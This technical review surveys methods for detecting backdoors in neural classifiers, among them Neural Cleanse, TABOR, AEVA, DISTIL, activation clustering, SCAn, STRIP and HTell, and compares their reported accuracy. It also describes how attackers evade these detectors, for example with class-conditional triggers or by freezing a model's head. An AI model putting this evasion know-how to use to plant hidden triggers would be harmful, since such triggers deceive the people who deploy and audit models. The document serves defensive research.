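Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) observe in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that Neural Cleanse amounts to finding the smallest adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a classifier on any image whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. The Neural Cleanse objective does not refer to poisoned training, so detection depends on the empirical assumption that adversarial patches for clean models are large, while planted triggers are small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that earlier papers left this assumption unstated.

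This explains the size limit on road signs, since a large enough trigger is at least as large as an ordinary adversarial patch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also say that the search can find only patterns that someone adds to an input and that work on any image. It cannot find a backdoor that responds to something already in the scene, such as an unusual car colour.

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) examine the false alarms more closely. The optimisation always ends somewhere, so it returns a pattern for every class, even in a clean model. They compared the patterns from one clean and one backdoored road-sign classifier and identified three problems. Some patterns were scattered or very large, some covered the sign itself, and some covered the real trigger along with a lot of its surroundings. TABOR adds penalties to discourage each of these:

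| Problem | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|
| Very large pattern | Size of the mask, and colour left outside it |
| Scattered pattern | Differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Pattern covers the main object | Loss for the correct class when the masked area is blank |
| Pattern includes irrelevant surroundings | Loss for the target class when only the pattern remains |

TABOR's last two penalties are a deleting test and a keeping test. The keeping test, L(c, f(m · t)), runs the classifier on the candidate pattern in an otherwise blank image, as a few-component probe does. TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the pattern's size, its smoothness, its success on clean images and the results of the deleting and keeping tests.

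Guo and colleagues tested white or black squares and Firefox logos as triggers, in different sizes and corners, on road signs and ImageNet. Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and did much worse than in its original evaluation. They report that TABOR distinguished clean from backdoored models in every setting, but it usually flagged some harmless classes in the backdoored ones. Its patterns also matched the planted triggers better than Neural Cleanse's did. For an 8 × 8 square in the bottom right corner of road signs, the overlap score (F1, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.97 for TABOR and 0.58 for Neural Cleanse.

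The evidence on false alarms is limited because the main comparison reports only one clean model per dataset. TABOR also assumes that the trigger is a simple shape in a corner. It penalizes triggers that cover the main object, so a real trigger such as a sticker in the middle of a sign would be penalized too.

Another way to remove false alarms is to check whether a pattern does more than imitate the target class. Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method, compares the internal changes that a candidate trigger causes with the natural differences between the two classes. If the changes largely match the differences, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. CSO-LLM penalizes words typical of a class for a similar reason. According to Reese and colleagues, adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

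### Searching with labels only

Neural Cleanse calculates its gradients from the model's weights, which someone who sees only labels cannot do. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) avoids the need for weights by working with inputs close to the point where the model's label changes.

They first simplify the search. Stamping a trigger adds the pattern m · t to the image and removes the pixels underneath, m · x. If the mask is small, leaving out the removal changes the loss by a limited amount. The defender can therefore look for a sparse pattern μ that pushes images towards the suspected class when simply added to them. AEVA then works as follows:

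1. Use images of the suspected class to move an image from another class close to the boundary between the two.
2. Make many slightly different random copies and record their labels. Near the boundary, some copies fall on each side, so the changes that produce the suspected class reveal the approximate gradient. AEVA uses 200 copies per estimate.
3. Use these estimates to find the pattern μ, and scale it so that its absolute values add up to 1.
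4. Record the largest value in the pattern, called the adversarial peak. Repeat with other images and keep the highest peak for each class.
5. Flag a class if its highest peak is an outlier among the classes.

The peak matters because the pattern for a backdoored class tends to concentrate on the trigger. Guo and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, the share of the pattern outside the trigger area goes to zero as the number of poisoned examples grows. They proved a similar result for kernel regression, a simpler relative of very wide neural networks. The evidence for ordinary deep networks is experimental.

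One image is not enough to distinguish a backdoored class from a clean one. In a CIFAR-10 network with a 4 × 4 trigger, about 47% of the peaks for the backdoored class fell within the range for clean classes. If the images are independent, the chance that six peaks in a row fall within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

The main test used 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. A detection counted only if AEVA flagged the right class and no others.

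| Dataset | Backdoored models identified | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

These results were comparable to those of Neural Cleanse and another detector that uses the weights, although AEVA used only labels and 40 clean images per class. Like them, it works less well on large triggers, which spread the pattern out and lower the peak. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was at least 71.7% for triggers smaller than 14 × 14 pixels, but AEVA could not identify the target class for larger ones. It also performed poorly when three or more of ten classes had backdoors.

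### Searching within an image generator

Even with extra penalties, a search over raw pixels can settle on a noisy pattern that would also fool a clean model. In *DISTIL* (2025), Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues restrict the search to patterns that a diffusion model can produce. Such a model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. DISTIL takes one that other researchers had trained and uses the suspect classifier to steer it.

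For each source class s and possible target c, DISTIL shifts every step by an amount proportional to

gradient of log [f(c | x) / f(s | x)]

where x is the unfinished image and f(c | x) is the classifier's score for class c. The shift makes the image look more like the target and less like the source to the classifier. DISTIL also adds random noise at each step, because a fragile adversarial pattern should stop working when the image changes slightly. After 50 steps, it accepts the image if the classifier assigns it to the target with high confidence, for example 95%, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

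The accepted image becomes the candidate trigger. DISTIL adds it to clean images of the source class and averages the target-class probability minus the source-class probability. The highest average over all pairs of classes is the model's suspicion score. DISTIL needs clean images to score the candidates but not to generate them.

DISTIL measures the pattern's strength rather than its size, which is what Neural Cleanse measures. This probably helps with triggers that cover the whole image. On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, DISTIL classified 88.5% of models correctly on average over 11 attacks and three datasets, 7.1 percentage points more than the next best method. Neural Cleanse averaged about 59%. For a pattern blended into CIFAR-10 images, DISTIL was right 93.4% of the time and Neural Cleanse 65.2%.

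The advantage was smaller on TrojAI's image classifiers, where most triggers are patches. The table gives the share of models classified correctly. K-Arm is a faster method related to Neural Cleanse that uses most of its running time on classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly.

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
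| 2 | 63.0% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 11 | 52.9% | 61.7% | 80.4% |

K-Arm did best in three of the six rounds, so a search over pixels can still be the better choice for patches. The image generator made the largest difference in round 11, where accuracy fell to 57.4% when Mirzaei and colleagues ran their own search directly on pixels.

Searching all pairs of classes takes a lot of computation, so a faster version tries only the most dissimilar source class for each target. In the paper's results, this version is 2.3 to 5.6 points less accurate in every round, although the paper describes it as losing no accuracy.

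For object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, DISTIL reached 63.7%, which is 9.4 points more than the next best method in the comparison but still not far above guessing. The comparison leaves out ODSCAN, a TrojAI method built for object detectors. Reese and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94% for ODSCAN on 594 models from two TrojAI rounds. The models in DISTIL's test came from one of those rounds.

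### Trigger inversion and weight analysis in TrojAI

TrojAI gives the broadest comparison between trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme, especially as the models grew larger, but the results for individual rounds are more mixed. For each of three rounds, the table gives the AUROC of one weight-analysis method and the best reported inversion result.

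| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The results of rounds 10 and 13 probably differ because weight analysis, like the one-pixel signature, needs reference models that resemble the suspect model. Round 10 used two architectures and a single dataset, while round 13 used several datasets and more varied architectures. Inversion tests each model's behaviour directly, so it depends less on having similar reference models.

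The quality of the inversion method also mattered a lot. In the first four image rounds, Purdue University's team had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92, while Indiana University's team had 0.61 to 0.71 in the three rounds where the report lists its result. Purdue scored 0.94 in both early text rounds on sentiment.

Some of the later successes among the report's inversion results came from other techniques. In two rounds on game-playing agents, the detector with an AUROC of 1.00 measured how sensitive the agents' decisions were to their inputs and did not reconstruct a trigger. In the language-model round that also had scores of 1.00, one method searched for the attacker's output text instead of the trigger, and another searched for unusually well-memorised sequences. These scores also depended on how reliably the backdoors worked. On 12 language models with less reliable triggers, the scores of the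 four best detectors varied widely, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing.

Reese and colleagues note that inversion assumes the trigger is small and consistent, at least in the network's internal representation. They add that it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger looks like an ordinary feature of the data, and that it needs careful tuning and a lot of computation. In round 10, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, although the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN needed only a few hundred seconds because it quickly dropped unpromising classes and locations.

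Weight analysis is much faster than inversion once the detector is trained, but it produces only a suspicion score. Inversion produces a pattern that the defender can test on clean inputs. The report suggests using weight analysis to screen large numbers of models, then inversion to check the flagged ones.

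## How does probing compare with detectors that read the network's activations?

A few-component probe changes the input and records the output. A defender who has the network's weights can also examine the activations in between. Suppose a backdoored network classifies a stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. The network gives real speed limit signs that label because of features like the number, but it labels the stop sign that way because of the note. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in the activations, even though the label is the same.

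Detectors that read activations don't depend on guesses about where the trigger is or how many components it has, but they require access to the inside of the network, and most also require examples for comparison.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method looks for poisoned examples in a training set and doesn't require any clean data:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data, run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
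2. Group the activations by class.
3. Reduce each class's activations to a few dimensions, because distances are less informative in very high-dimensional spaces.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which minimises the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters contains poisoned examples.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

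- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves. In poisoned classes, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones, so if the attacker had poisoned 10% of the class, one cluster held about 10% of it.
- **Silhouette score.** For each point, this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to points in the other. A high average means that the two clusters are well separated. The paper suggests a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
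- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. In an invented example, the new network classifies 20 of 300 "speed limit" images as speed limits and 270 as stop signs. The ratio, 20/270, is far below the suggested threshold of 1, so the cluster is probably poisoned.

The method separated poisoned from legitimate data for handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of the text. The defender can also find the trigger by looking at the suspicious cluster, which for road signs consisted of stop signs with Post-it notes.

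Other work found clustering less reliable in some cases. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned activations are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10, the kind of trigger that best suits a single-component probe. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that nobody had planted. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher.

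### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each training example separately instead of splitting the class in two. If R(x) is the activations for example x and R̄ is the average for its class, the score is

outlier score = [(R(x) − R̄) · v]²

where v is the direction in which the activations of the class vary most. Poisoned examples shift the activations in a common direction, so if the shift is large enough, v will point roughly that way. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains the network.

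In an invented two-dimensional example, v is the horizontal direction. Relative to the class average, a clean image is at (0.5, 3.9) and a poisoned one is at (4, 0.3). They are almost equally far from the average, but the clean image scores 0.25 and the poisoned one 16. Tran and colleagues likewise found that the lengths of the activation vectors overlapped too much to separate the two groups.

The method can provably separate clean from poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With 5% poisoning, this condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart, and with 1%, about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant is somewhat arbitrary, but it shows why rare poison is harder to find.

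A single-pixel trigger, used in two CIFAR-10 experiments, can leave a clear trace in the activations. Adding poisoned planes to the "bird" class raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along v, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second-largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Across the attacks tested, removing the outliers and retraining reduced misclassification of triggered images to within 1% of the rate for a clean network. The method did not work on raw pixels, which suggests that the network amplifies the trigger's signal.

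*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the spectral signature method to models that process program code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### Triggers that work on only one class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, provide some of the most direct evidence that a trigger can be sufficient by itself, which few-component probes assume. They put a small box on road signs from one class, relabelled them and added them to the training data, where they made up 0.5% of the images. The network then classified 54.6% of images carrying the trigger, drawn from all classes, as the target class. When the trigger was placed on random images that belonged to no class, which play the same role as a probe's fill value, it worked 98.7% of the time.

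Tang and colleagues then showed that an attacker can prevent this with a class-conditional trigger. When relabelled images from the source class made up 2% of the training data and cover images (correctly labelled images with the trigger) made up 1%, the trigger worked on 98.0% of source-class images but only 4.7% of others. The activations depended on the original sign as well as the trigger, and triggered images were much harder to distinguish from genuine members of the target class.

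The table shows the false alarm rate of each detector when its threshold is set to detect 95% of attacks. The first three rows concern whole classes and the last two concern single images.

| Detector | Road signs, ordinary trigger | Road signs, class-conditional | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
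| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
| SCAn, single images | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |

SentiNet is the closest of these to a few-component probe. It finds the part of an image that determines the prediction and pastes it onto clean images. On road signs, it failed even when Tang and colleagues gave it the exact trigger, because a trigger that works on one source class has little effect on clean images from the other 42. A probe on a blank background would probably fail too, because the background contains no evidence for the source class. Pasting the candidate trigger onto clean images and counting the results separately for each class should still reveal the backdoor.

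SCAn, Tang and colleagues' own detector, compares each class with the others. It treats an image's activations as r = μ + e, where μ is the centre of its class and e is variation from things like lighting and pose. It assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class. A class that contains triggered images should then have two centres, μ₁ for genuine members and μ₂ for triggered ones. For each class, SCAn calculates how much better two centres fit than one:

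J = sum of [d(r, μ)² − d(r, μⱼ)²], where d(r, μ)² = (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ)

The sum runs over all images in the class, μⱼ is the centre of the group SCAn assigns the image to, and S describes the normal variation, which SCAn estimates from clean images. SCAn then applies an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse to the J values of all classes.

Dividing by the normal variation lets SCAn find groups that ordinary clustering misses. Suppose two groups are 3 units apart in a direction where images normally vary by 0.5, but images vary by 5 in another direction. K-means would tend to split the class along the second direction. After SCAn divides by the normal variation, the gap between the groups is 6, so it stands out.

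SCAn requires the training data and some clean images, though 0.3% of the dataset was enough in one test. When it screens inputs one at a time, it becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered images. With 1% of the road-sign data as clean images, it began to miss some target classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets.

### Screening inputs with a guaranteed false alarm rate

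Buyers of a finished model rarely have its training data. At the 2023 NeurIPS conference, Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented an input-screening method that needs only the model and about 1,000 clean examples. It works on both images and text because it reads activations, which are lists of numbers in either case. For an input x with activations φ(x), the suspicion score is

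s(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ), where M = (1 − β) · S + β · a · I

Here μ is the average of the clean examples' activations, S is their covariance matrix, a is their average variance per dimension and I is the identity matrix. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input is from the average relative to the normal variation in each direction. With hundreds of dimensions, 1,000 examples give an unreliable estimate of S, so the second term of M makes the variation more equal across directions. Xian and colleagues used β = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and road signs and β = 0.7 for text.

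The defender chooses a maximum false alarm rate α and a small probability δ that the true rate will exceed it. With n clean examples, the threshold is the score that is higher than this share of the clean scores:

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.043. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the defender has to set the threshold so that only about 7 of the 1,000 clean scores (0.7%) exceed it. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take more than 18,400 examples.

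The guarantee requires future clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the examples, so it may not hold if the camera or writing style changes. The scores must also be independent and continuous. Using the same examples to calculate μ and set the threshold can violate independence, so Xian and colleagues choose β by checking that scores from two separate subsets have similar distributions. The detection rate has no matching guarantee because the defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like.

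The guarantee applies to any score that meets these conditions, so a defender could also use it for few-component probes. For example, they could record the largest pair effect in each of 1,000 clean images and set the threshold in the same way.

Across ten attacks, the activation score averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on road signs. The two lowest results were on road signs, 0.71 for a class-conditional trigger and 0.76 for a wave pattern over the whole image. For text, Xian and colleagues tested two attacks on a film-review classifier based on the language model BERT. Their method beat STRIP, which perturbs the input, on both attacks, but two simpler detectors that also read activations did better than their method on one.

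### Following an input through the layers

Some attackers train networks so that triggered and genuine activations mix in the later layers. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, try to detect these attacks by following an input through the whole network. At each layer, TED++ does the following:

1. Sort the clean examples by how close their activations are to those of the input.
2. Record the rank of the closest example that belongs to the class the network predicted for the input.
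3. If even that example is unusually far away compared with the distances between clean examples, replace the rank with the worst possible one.

The third step distinguishes TED++ from an earlier method, TED. A triggered input can be far from every clean example and still have a member of the target class as its nearest neighbour, so it can look normal when judged by rank alone.

Each input has one rank per layer. In an invented example with 50 clean examples and four layers, a genuine speed limit sign has ranks 3, 1, 1 and 1, while a triggered stop sign has 20, 14, 50 and 1. The triggered sign's ranks are abnormal in every layer except the last. TED++ uses principal component analysis to learn the usual patterns of ranks from clean examples, and flags an input if these patterns reproduce its ranks poorly.

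Le and colleagues tested nine attacks on ResNet-18. The table shows the average AUROC for different numbers of clean examples per class.

| Clean examples per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | Road signs, TED | Road signs, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

With five examples per class, TED++ had an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on road signs for the class-conditional attack that Tang and colleagues introduced. It also detected the two attacks that mix the activations, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 1.00. Le and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.95 in almost all cases, but 7 of these 18 results were lower. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average AUROC over four attacks was 0.89.

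TED++ runs the classifier once per input, then compares the activations at every layer with those of the clean examples. Le and colleagues report that it takes about as long as other screening methods on ResNet-18, but the comparisons could require a lot of computation in very deep networks.

### Feeding random vectors to the final part of the network

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which inspects a model without using any images from its task. HTell divides the classifier into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of activations, and a head, which turns those activations into class scores. It feeds random vectors directly to the head and checks whether one class gets unusually high probabilities.

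This resembles running few-component probes on a blank background and looking for a class that wins too often. Both use inputs with little ordinary evidence, but HTell's vectors contain no trigger or part of one. It relies on poisoned training having enlarged the region of activations that the head assigns to the target class. For most architectures, the suspicion score is the highest average probability of any class:

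highest value over classes i of (1/N) · [p₁(i) + p₂(i) + … + p_N(i)]

where p_n(i) is the probability of class i for the nth random vector. In one experiment, the threshold was 0.179 for a task with ten classes, where an even split would give each class 0.10.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell against 21 types of attack, some only in separate, smaller tests. In the main test, on 4,850 backdoored models and 426 clean ones, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It averaged 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics processor. In a test with fewer models, HTell detected 98% to 99% of the backdoored models for the three larger datasets, while Neural Cleanse detected 53% to 61%.

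Yu and colleagues call HTell data-free, but they trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose its settings for each architecture. This drawback is similar to the one-pixel signature's, though a defender could reuse the settings for many models. Detecting all-to-all attacks, which have no single target class, requires a different version of HTell that compares a model with known clean ones. This version detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones.

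An attacker who knows about HTell can evade it by training a clean model first, then freezing the head and planting the backdoor in the backbone. This reduced the detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on road signs, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Feeding in the random vectors one block earlier restored detection to about 90%, but an attacker might be able to freeze that block too.

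### Access, data and cost

The table compares what each method needs and what it gives the defender. The number for few-component probes is based on an image cut into 196 patches, with each patch tested alone and in every possible pair.

| Method | Access | Data | Classifier runs | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-component probes | Class scores | A suspicious image | 19,306 per image | Which components produce the class |
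| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | Activations | Training set | One per training example | Which examples look poisoned |
| SCAn | Activations | Training set and clean images | One per example | Target class and suspicious images |
| Xian and colleagues | Activations of one layer | About 1,000 clean examples | One per input | Whether the input is suspicious |
| TED++ | Activations of all layers | At least 2 clean examples per class | One per input | Whether the input is suspicious |
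| HTell | Head of the network | Reference models | Random vectors through the head only | Whether there is a backdoor, and often its target |

Few-component probes require the least access of the methods in the table, because only they can work from class scores alone. They also need clean examples only to confirm a candidate.

The activation methods usually take much less computation to run. Collecting activations for all 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set takes fewer runs than testing every patch and pair of patches in three images. This comparison doesn't include training the network, or retraining it after removing suspicious examples.

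Probing is more useful when the defender wants to know what the trigger is. Xian and colleagues' method and TED++ flag an input without showing which part of it is responsible, and HTell identifies a class but not the trigger pattern. A defender with access to activations could use them to screen inputs with little compute, then run the halving search on the flagged ones. For text, CSO-LLM combines a search over tokens with a penalty based on activations.

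### Triggers spread over the whole image

Activation methods should do better than probes of one or two components when no small part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. The table shows the AUROC of two activation methods for triggers that cover the whole image. The researchers trained their networks separately, so small differences between the columns don't mean much.

| Trigger | Dataset | Xian and colleagues | TED++, five examples per class |
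|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Blended pattern | Road signs | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | Road signs | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the differential-analysis experiments, pasting image regions alone detected the warp trigger on CIFAR-10 no better than guessing. This evidence is indirect because those experiments used different networks and regions much larger than one or two pixels.

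None of the papers on these activation methods tests one- or two-component probes. The nearest comparison on a shared benchmark is by Huang and colleagues, who found that Cognitive Distillation did better on average than both activation clustering and spectral signatures. Most of the attacks they tested covered the whole image, so methods that look for a sufficient part of the input can beat older activation methods even when the trigger is spread out. But Cognitive Distillation can keep hundreds of pixels, far more than a few-component probe.

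## How does probing compare with detectors that disturb an incoming input?

An attacker wants the trigger to work on any image, so the classifier's prediction for a triggered image is unusually hard to change by disturbing the image. If a defender blends a clean photo of a stop sign with photos of other signs, the classifier should become uncertain. If the stop sign carries a trigger for "speed limit", the classifier may keep predicting "speed limit" whatever the defender mixes in. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to screen inputs, and it needs only class scores and some clean images.

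### Blending a suspect image with clean ones

STRIP works as follows:

1. Draw N clean images at random. The main tests used N = 100.
2. Blend each one with the suspect image, so that both stay partly visible.
3. Run the classifier on every blend and record the class probabilities.
4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction and average the results. Entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain and highest when it rates all classes as equally likely.
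5. Flag the suspect image if the average is below a threshold.

The average entropy is

H = −(1/N) · sum over blends n and classes i of p_n(i) · log₂ p_n(i)

where p_n(i) is the probability of class i for the nth blend. The table gives an invented example with three blends. The probabilities are for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield", in that order.

| Blend | Clean stop sign | Entropy | Stop sign with trigger | Entropy |
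|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 1.44 | | 0.18 |

The formula measures the classifier's confidence on each blend, not whether the blends get the same label. A clean image could therefore cause a false alarm if every blend gets a high-confidence prediction, even if the predicted class differs each time.

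The defender sets the threshold without any triggered examples. They measure the entropy of clean images, assume it is normally distributed and pick the value that gives the desired false alarm rate. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. The table shows the false acceptance rate, the share of triggered images that STRIP missed.

| Dataset and trigger | Missed at 2% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.5% |
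|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not tested |
| Handwritten digits, heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| German road signs, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports an average miss rate of 0.46% at a false alarm rate of 1%. It also states that the miss rate always stays below 1% at that setting, but the result for the square trigger on the digits contradicts this.

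STRIP depends on the trigger working almost every time, as it did in these attacks. In a follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested STRIP on a public road-sign model from the Neural Cleanse project, where the trigger worked 97.44% of the time. STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 3%.

An attacker can also train the model to evade the detector. Gao, Xu and colleagues blended poisoned images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. But the entropy of clean images, which normally averages about 1.1, rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A defender would notice from the clean images alone that something was wrong with the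 model.

### Replacing words in a text

Two texts can't be blended like two images, so STRIP-ViTA, the version by Gao, Kim and colleagues, replaces words. In each copy of a suspect text, it replaces a random 70% of the words with the most distinctive words from a clean text, those that are frequent there but rare elsewhere. The rest of the method is the same.

The film reviews in the test were 100 words long, and the trigger was seven words, such as "jerky" and "radiant", at fixed positions. The other task was to sort 150-word consumer complaints about financial products into ten classes, with a ten-word trigger. The table gives the share of triggered texts that the method missed.

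| Task and network | Missed at 5% false alarms | At 3% | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, LSTM, replacements from both classes | 6.50% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Reviews, LSTM, replacements from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |

With only two classes, half of the replacement texts would support the label the review already has. Drawing the words from the opposite class avoids this.

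The abstract gives an average miss rate of 1.1% at a false alarm rate of 3%. That is the average of 2.05% and 0.15%, so it seems to leave out the LSTM for complaints. Including it raises the average to 1.9%. Triggers are also much harder to detect in text than in images at low false alarm rates. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the detector would miss between 13% and 37% of triggered texts.

Low false alarm rates were even harder to achieve when one model had several triggers. Gao, Kim and colleagues gave each of the ten complaint classes its own trigger. When false alarms were limited to 0.5% or 1%, the method missed a large share of the texts with some of these triggers, because a few clean texts had extremely low entropy and pulled the threshold down. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed less than 3% for every trigger. When all ten triggers led to the same class, it missed less than 2%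 at a false alarm rate of 3%. Both attacks had the obvious side effect of lowering clean accuracy from 78.9% to about 64%.

The seven-word trigger also provides some evidence that probes keeping only one or two words could work. If STRIP-ViTA keeps 30 of 100 words, an average copy contains about two of the seven trigger words, and about one copy in 8,000 contains all seven. Most triggered reviews still had low entropy, so a fragment of the trigger was probably enough to activate the backdoor in most copies.

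Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *RAP*. They inserted the trigger word "cf" into texts of 200 random words and gave these texts to two backdoored product-review classifiers, which labelled them "positive" at least 99.5% of the time. This test is close to a single-component probe with random words as the fill.

Their detector, RAP, needs only two predictions per text. The defender takes a rare word and adjusts the numbers that represent it inside the model until adding the word to clean texts of a protected class lowers that class's probability by a set amount, such as 0.1. If adding the word to a suspect text barely lowers the probability, a trigger is probably keeping it high. RAP takes much less computation than STRIP-ViTA, but it requires access to the model's weights and a guess at which class the attacker is targeting.

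### Random mixtures and chosen parts

STRIP and few-component probes both test whether a prediction survives when most of the input changes. One formula describes both:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · z

Here x is the suspect image, m is the fraction of x kept at each pixel, and z replaces what is removed. In STRIP, z is a clean image and m has the same value everywhere, such as 0.5. In a few-component probe, z is the fill value and m is 1 for the chosen components and 0 for all others. STRIP-ViTA is in between, because it keeps a random 30% of the words and none of the rest.

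The choice of m explains why the methods need different amounts of computation. Every STRIP blend contains a faint copy of the whole trigger, so any blend can reveal it if the trigger still works when faint, as it often does. Even with a trigger that was 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.10% of triggered images. A random 30% of a text contains both words of a two-word trigger about 9% of the time, but a random pair of words from a 200-word text has only a 1 in 19,900 chance of being the trigger. A defender who keeps only two words therefore has to go through the pairs systematically.

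In return, the probe shows which components are responsible. STRIP gives only one number for the whole image, since all its blends keep every pixel to the same degree. STRIP-ViTA could help identify the trigger words if the defender recorded which words each copy kept. For a one-word trigger, the classifier should assign the target class to nearly all the copies that kept the word and to few of the others. Gao, Kim and colleagues don't use this information, but a later method for images does something similar.

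### Masking patches and restoring them

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, use a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing parts of images. It can usually restore the content of a picture from a quarter of its patches, but it has no reason to restore a trigger. Their method, BDMAE, needs only labels and no clean images from the task:

1. Divide the image into 196 patches, mask 75% of them at random and let the autoencoder fill the gaps. Do this 25 times.
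2. Classify each restored image. Give every patch a label score, the share of the 25 tries in which the patch was masked and the label changed.
3. Give every patch an image score too, based on how much the restored version differs from the original.
4. Refine both scores ten times by masking groups of suspicious patches, preferably neighbours, and checking the label. If it changes, raise the scores of the masked patches and lower those of the other suspicious ones.
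5. Restore the patches with the highest scores and classify the repaired image.

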